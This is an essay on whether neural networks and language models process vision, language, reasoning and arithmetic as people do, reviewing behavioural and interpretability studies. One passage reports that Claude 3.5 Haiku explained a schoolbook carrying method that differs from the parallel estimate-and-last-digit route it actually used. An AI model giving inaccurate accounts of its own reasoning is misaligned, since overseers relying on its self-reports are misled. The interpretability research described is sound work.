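Two clocks can look the same from outside and always show the same time, even though one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who opened only the digital one would be wrong to conclude that the other was digital too. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin used this example in 2023 to criticise a common way of arguing from neural networks to minds. Kodner, Payne and Heinz repeated it in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language.

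Guest and Martin argue that a network that behaves as people do need not work as they do, even though one that worked as they do should behave like them. We need some other reason to think that networks are plausible models of people, and Kodner and colleagues thought that what we know about language models suggests that they are not. Children hear at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear. It learnt by a procedure that passes errors backwards through the network, which neuroscientists doubt that brains can do. It could also refer back to the last 2,000 or so words exactly, which human working memory cannot do.

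Van der Velde (2022), in *Towards a neural architecture of language*, made a similar argument from the amount of training that networks and children need. A traveller can cover a thousand miles by bicycle in days or by racing car in hours, and we can infer from the difference in time that the mechanisms differ. The difference in training is good evidence that networks and children learn differently, but weaker evidence about how they answer once they have learnt. One pupil may learn the formula n(n+1)/2 in a single lesson and another only after a thousand examples, yet both may then use it in the same way.

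Kodner and colleagues also argued that we learn more from a network's failures than from its successes, because a success may come from a shortcut. In one widely used test, models should prefer "A niece of most senators hasn't" to the version with "haven't". A model could get every such item right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun, without any grasp of the sentence's structure. In another case, models answering multiple-choice questions about pictures were right 65.7 per cent of the time. They were still right 52.9 per cent of the time when they saw only the four possible answers, where random guessing would give 25 per cent.

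Mistakes made during learning are harder to reproduce by a shortcut. Children quite often say "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely invent an irregular form such as "wang" for "winged". Kodner and colleagues reported that networks built over decades, up to 2023, had failed to reproduce this imbalance. They admitted that this is evidence only against those networks, not every network that could be built.

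Psychologists who study vision have made similar complaints. Bowers and Malhotra (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, wrote that current deep networks (networks with many layers) "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". Bowers also complains on his University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, that researchers often draw causal conclusions from correlational studies. In ordinary photographs a cat's outline and fur appear together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur will agree with a person who recognises them by their outline. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from surface by making pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly labelled that picture a cat, while the standard networks of the time mostly labelled it an elephant.

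Bowers and several co-authors have asked for more tests of this sort, which they call *severe*. The idea comes from the philosophy of statistics, and Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) welcomed its application to neural networks. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed if it were false. Checking whether a network agrees with people on ordinary photographs is not a severe test, because a network that relied on texture would pass too.

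How much of human vision a model must reproduce depends on how detailed the comparison is. Bowers has pointed out that people see fine detail and colour only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, move their eyes about three times a second, and can hold about four items in visual memory. A network that takes in a whole photograph at one resolution has none of these limits, so it can't be a model of how a person looks at a scene. It might still share a step with people in the processing that follows a single glance, but anyone who claims this should say which step.

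### Why a good fit might count

Some defenders of networks as models of people think that matching human behaviour is not enough to show that a network works as people do. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, wanted psychologists to treat networks as candidate models. The usual hand-built model of a mental process has fewer than 20 adjustable numbers and cannot take a photograph as input, so a psychologist has to decide in advance which features matter. A network works from the picture itself and may arrive at a solution the psychologist had not thought of. But they also complained that researchers had been comparing networks with people too crudely. They recommended comparing response times and the course of learning as well as answers, which would bring the comparison closer to Pylyshyn's tests of strong equivalence.

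The best evidence that these networks work as people do comes from comparing many of them at once. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting the next word, the better it predicted brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences. They thought engineers might be converging on designs that "capture key aspects of language processing in the human mind and brain". The trend is more informative than one network's good score because it could have failed to appear. It suggests that prediction matters to both language models and the brain.

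Van der Velde objected that the match was indirect. Schrimpf's team used 80 per cent of the data to fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's, then used it to predict the rest. A language model is also a kind of summary of what people have written, so it would be surprising if nothing in it corresponded to how the brain represents meaning. A third factor could also explain the trend, since a model that distinguishes more aspects of a sentence will probably predict both words and brain scans better.

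### Do they make the same mistakes?

Since shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, researchers need a way to measure them. In 2020 Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed *error consistency*. Suppose two systems label the same pictures, and are right on proportions p and q of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be right together or wrong together on a proportion

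e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the pictures. If they actually do so on a proportion o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for mistakes on exactly the same pictures. Two systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time should agree in this sense on 68 per cent of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

The networks that Geirhos and his co-authors tested were highly consistent with one another, even when their designs differed considerably. People were also consistent with other people, but κ between people and networks was little above zero. Two systems could have the same accuracy but find hardly any of the same pictures difficult, and comparing their scores would not reveal this. By 2021 the same group found that networks trained on far larger sets of pictures came closer to people on this measure,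 so the 2020 result does not hold for networks in general.

The measure has two weaknesses. It records only whether each answer is right, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a lorry count as making the same error. A gap in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If one system is right on 95 per cent of pictures and the other on 60 per cent, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 65 per cent, and chance alone would give 59 per cent. The highest possible κ is then 0.06/0.41, or about 0.15. A network much more accurate than people will therefore have a low κ even if people also get wrong every picture it gets wrong.

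### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to match human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called it a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that others can build on. They published it in *Nature* under a more cautious title, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

Binz's team collected the records of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices, and wrote them out in ordinary English. They then further trained Llama, Meta's language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing.

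Centaur gives a probability to each thing a person might do next. Its score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. Centaur scored about 0.44 on the new participants, and the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks scored about 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, reports that Centaur beat the existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

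Predicting new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz's team also changed the experiments. They replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had offered two, and tried logic problems of a kind missing from the training data. Centaur still predicted people better than the alternatives. This suggests that it had not just memorised particular experiments. It is much weaker evidence that Centaur works as people do, because any good summary of how people choose might also predict their choices in the changed experiments.

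The spaceship task is the best place to look for the process behind people's choices. Participants choose one of two ships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other one, and on arrival the participant picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Some people return to a ship that has led to treasure, which psychologists call *model-free* choice. Others consider where each ship usually goes, which is *model-based* choice. The two produce different choices after an unusual flight leads to treasure. A model-free person takes the same ship again, while a model-based person switches because the other ship is more likely to go to that planet.

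When Centaur played the task by itself, its simulated participants ranged from model-free to model-based in much the same proportions as people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces this pattern of human shortcomings, but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for judging the first choice in a model-based way. Nobody wrote any mechanism for choosing ships into Centaur, but training may have produced one that nobody has found. The better objection is that Centaur had learnt from records of people doing similar tasks, so its simulated participants would probably fall into human proportions whether or not they chose ships the way people do.

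Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relied on the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed or replaced parts of the text:

| Condition | What Centaur received | Result against the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions and a record of each trial | Better on all four tasks |
| No instructions | The record of each trial | Better on all four |
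| Misleading | An order always to answer J, then the record | Better on all four |
| No context | Only the sequence of earlier choices | Better on two of the four |

Centaur did worse in every altered condition than in the original one, so the wording did affect its predictions. But a person given the misleading order would have pressed J every time. Centaur failed to simulate such a participant because it kept predicting the choices of people who had received the real instructions. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

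The condition without instructions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in which garden, and after each decision the record shows how many points they won or would have won. A sensible person could work out the task from that. The condition without any context is more revealing because it leaves only a string of key presses. Centaur could still beat specialised models on two tasks, presumably because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices in predictable ways. These habits may be superficial, but people do have them, and the specialised models had left them out. So if Centaur beats a model of learning, that does not show that it has a better account of learning, since it may only have captured more of the patterns in how people press keys.

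Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a unified model of behaviour without any cognition in it. Binz's team had described a use for Centaur that does not require it to think as people do. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain in words how people chose between two products based on experts' ratings. The suggested explanation was that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a scale where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. Among the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, the team found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert even without a tie. A revised rule that combined the two considerations scored 71.7.

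This is a good way to find theories, but it also shows the limits of fit. A one-line formula and a network with billions of connections predicted the same people's behaviour equally well, so we cannot tell from their scores which of them, if either, works as those people did.

### Would the right model win?

Researchers often compare how well several networks predict human answers and take the best predictor to be the most like us. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether this method would pick the right network if one of those compared had produced the answers. Nobody can check this with human data, because the true process is unknown. They therefore made artificial data from a known source, a technique called *model recovery*.

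They began with a large experiment in which people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. Its organisers had collected 4.7 million of these choices, using 1,854 photographs of objects. A network that recognises pictures turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and the more alike two lists are, the more similar the network treats the pictures. Each photograph gets a weight w = exp(s/T), where s is the similarity between the other two photographs and T controls how random the choices are. The probability that the network picks the first photograph as the odd one out is its share of the total weight:

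w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Suppose a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 to a car, and T is 1. The car then has a weight of 7.39 and the two animals have a weight of 1 each, so the network picks the car with probability 7.39/9.39, or about 79 per cent.

Networks do not predict people very well in this raw form. Researchers usually first find, for each network, the linear formula that reweights and mixes its numbers to best fit the human choices. If a network describes each picture with 1,000 numbers, the formula has a million adjustable coefficients. After this adjustment, several of the 20 networks in the study predicted people about as well as possible given how often people disagree with one another, and none was significantly better than all the others.

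Avitan and Golan then took one adjusted network and used its probabilities to generate artificial answers, setting T so that these answers were as variable as human ones. They returned all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the data, to their raw form and fitted a new formula for each to some of the artificial answers. They then tested how well each network predicted the remaining answers, which were for photographs not used in fitting. The method succeeded if the network that had produced the data predicted best. Avitan and Golan repeated this 30 times for each network, making 600 trials for each amount of data. Picking a network at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

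With a few thousand answers to fit, the right network ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000 answers, more than most experiments collect, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent of the time. Adding ten more networks to the comparison lowered this last figure to about 70 per cent.

The mistakes followed a pattern. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was repeatedly the best match for data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked, on average, worse than second on their own data. Avitan and Golan considered whether some networks had an advantage because they had more numbers to adjust, but recovery did not improve when every network had 500. The mistakes came mainly from how much the formula had to change a network to make it resemble people. After drastic changes, other networks could predict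 a network's answers better than it could itself.

Less flexible fitting helped to identify the right network but made the predictions worse. A researcher who wants the highest score will therefore choose the most flexible method, which makes the networks hardest to tell apart. Höfling and colleagues had a similar problem with their video models.

In one respect these figures make the method look better than it is, because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas a human brain is not one of 20 picture-recognising networks. But the figures apply to one task and one set of networks, and Avitan and Golan warned that they are little guide to how bad the problem is for brain recordings. They recommended choosing the photographs on which the networks disagree most, which in Moore's terms means finding an input that separates two machines rather than repeating millions that do not.

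### Stew on the table

Researchers can switch off part of a network and see what changes, which they can rarely do with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, combined this method with a comparison of behaviour. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79 per cent of people said so. When the problem was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent of people answered "colder".

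If people answered by working through an abstract model of the situation, the change from coffee to stew should have made no difference. People were right on 71 per cent of the problems overall. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group the questions they had got wrong again, they tended to repeat their mistakes and defend them, so carelessness is not the whole explanation. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.)

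Many of the problems that were hard for people were also hard for the language models. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. When only a word such as "coffee" changed, the correlation was 0.40. Larger models such as GPT-5.2, which got 87 per cent correct, matched people less well because they did better than people.

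Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word of the text to another. They ran the model on a problem, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads mattered more when the difference was irrelevant, such as a mountain in place of a painting, and others when it changed the right answer, such as "south" in place of "north". The first kind predicted human accuracy better. Compared with switching off random heads, switching off the first kind also reduced the model's match with people much more, and switching off the second kind reduced it less. The results were similar across 15 models.

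They concluded that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. For the models, the experiment supports a causal claim, because removing those heads made their answers less humanlike. Part of the effect may be general damage, since removing the first kind of head also reduced the models' accuracy more. The result is also less surprising than it sounds. If two problems differ only in the word "coffee" or "stew", a head that ignores the difference can't explain why people, or the model, find one harder.

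For people, the claim still rests on matching answers, because no one disabled any part of the participants' brains. One system may also have copied from the other, as with the manuscripts that shared errors. Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether participants had copied from models, for instance by asking a chatbot. They looked for a separate cluster of participants whose answers were suspiciously similar to the models' and found none. Copying in the other direction is harder to exclude, because language models learn from what people write. A model could learn the human habit of associating stew with stoves without learning the process that produces it in people.

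Even so, the study weakens the common argument that if irrelevant changes in wording affect a language model's answers, the model does not really reason. Such changes affect people's answers too, so anyone who uses this test has to accept that people often fail it.

### Missing the gorilla

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) also found that models behave like people, but drew the opposite conclusion about the process. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. In a later version, 83 per cent of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules missed a gorilla the size of a matchbox, although many of them had looked straight at it.

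Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a nodule and a second, life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four language models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. Shin also pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but usually did when asked to describe everything in the image. Two of the four models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each answer mentioned the finding or the object. When Shin re-scored Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge, the main rates did not change.

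On the usual account, people miss the gorilla because attention has a limited capacity and counting uses it up. Shin argued that language models have no such bottleneck and that the instruction instead narrows what they report. Consistent with this, answers averaged 189 characters for a single narrow question and 1,770 for the open instruction, and when longer lists of questions drew longer answers, some models began to mention the dangerous finding again. Claude Opus 4.8, which Shin tested separately, nearly always mentioned the finding even when told not to.

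This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but Shin inferred it from the models' answers and general design without looking at what happened inside them. The comparison also leaves out that the original experimenters asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. Those who missed the gorilla said no, whereas someone who had seen it and thought it irrelevant to the count would have said yes. Asking a model the same question after it had counted the ribs, with the image still available, would be a closer test. If it then described the star, it would only have failed to report the star earlier. If it answered that there was no star, the resemblance to people would be deeper than Shin believes.

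The two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions from similar kinds of match, and the weak point in both is an assumption about a process that nobody observed. Studdiford and Lupyan intervened in the models and assumed that people work the same way, while Shin relied on psychologists' account of people and assumed that the models work differently.

### Two ways to add round a clock

Looking inside a network can settle some questions that its answers leave open. The clearest example, from 2023, concerns *modular addition*, in which counting starts over after a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 5 is 3.

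Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add hours on a clock with 113 hours, then worked out how it did so. It had learnt to place the numbers round circles and add their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design learnt another method. These networks also placed the numbers round a circle, but then took the point halfway between the two being added. The point halfway between 10 and 5 lies at 225 degrees. The point halfway between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies opposite, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two directions, so the network can get the answer from which line the midpoint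 is on. Zhong's team called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza, because the lines cut the circle into slices. Some networks used both at once.

The Pizza method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are x degrees apart on a circle with a radius of 1, their midpoint is cos(x/2) from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for 1 and 2, only 0.26 for 10 and 5, and zero for 10 and 4, which are opposite. A midpoint at the centre lies on every line, so it gives no answer. Zhong's networks avoided this problem partly because their clock had 59 hours, so no two numbers were exactly opposite. They also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. The networks answered correctly, but those that relied on the Pizza method gave their answers with lower confidence when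 the numbers were far apart. An observer who recorded only whether answers were right would have missed this, just as one who ignored response times would have missed Sternberg's straight line.

These networks had the same task and nearly the same design but learned different algorithms. That is a reason to be cautious about inferring a shared process from the fact that a task has few solutions. The inference holds up better at a coarser level of description, since both kinds of network represent the numbers as points on circles.

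### Adding one way and explaining another

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts affected the answer, and checked some of these effects by changing activity in the original model.

The researchers found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

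Pylyshyn recommended comparing what people say as they solve a problem with the stages of a program. For Claude's addition, this comparison would have wrongly suggested that Claude works as people do. A schoolchild who used the carrying method would give the same answer as Claude and describe the same method, but only the child's description would be true. Claude had presumably learnt from human writing how people explain sums, and had learnt separately how to do them.

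In principle, the two methods should produce different errors. A pupil who forgets to carry writes 85 instead of 95. An estimate can miss in either direction, so a system that combines an estimate with an exact last digit should sometimes answer 105. Checking a model's errors for this pattern would be a better test than asking it how it did the sum. The same check would be worth running on people, because many adults who add in their heads probably estimate as well, and their reports of how they do it may be no more reliable than Claude's.

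The Anthropic study's finding is about one model released in 2024, so we can't infer from it how later models add, especially those that write out their working before they answer. The researchers also acknowledged limits to their method. The simplified copy does not reproduce everything the original does, and they estimated that tracing gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

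### More than one explanation

Even when researchers can see every part of a network, they may find more than one good explanation of what it does. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025 on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their tasks was "exclusive or", which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One program can compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another can check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two programs always give the same output but take different steps.

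Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways. Some look for a small group of units that can do the task by itself, then work out what each unit contributes. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network that carry out its steps. They test the match by changing those parts and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux's team found that both methods led to more than one explanation. Several different groups of units could do the task, each group could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm passed the test. The same algorithm could also fit different parts of the same network.

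The problem of identifiability therefore applies to a network's internal workings as well as to its inputs and outputs. How serious it is depends on the purpose. As Méloux and colleagues noted, an engineer who wants to predict a network's behaviour or correct a fault may be content with any explanation that works. But someone who claims that a network and a person share an algorithm is relying on one particular explanation, and needs a reason to prefer it if others fit the network just as well.

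Testing a network's internal workings still rules out many explanations. The networks in this study were tiny, and researchers can reject some of the extra explanations by requiring an explanation to account for every active unit, or to hold for inputs outside the training data as well. If a network adds by carrying, some part of it must represent the 1 carried from 6 + 9, and changing that part should turn 95 into 85 without affecting the 5. If a thorough search finds no such part, researchers can rule out the schoolbook method, even if many other explanations remain.
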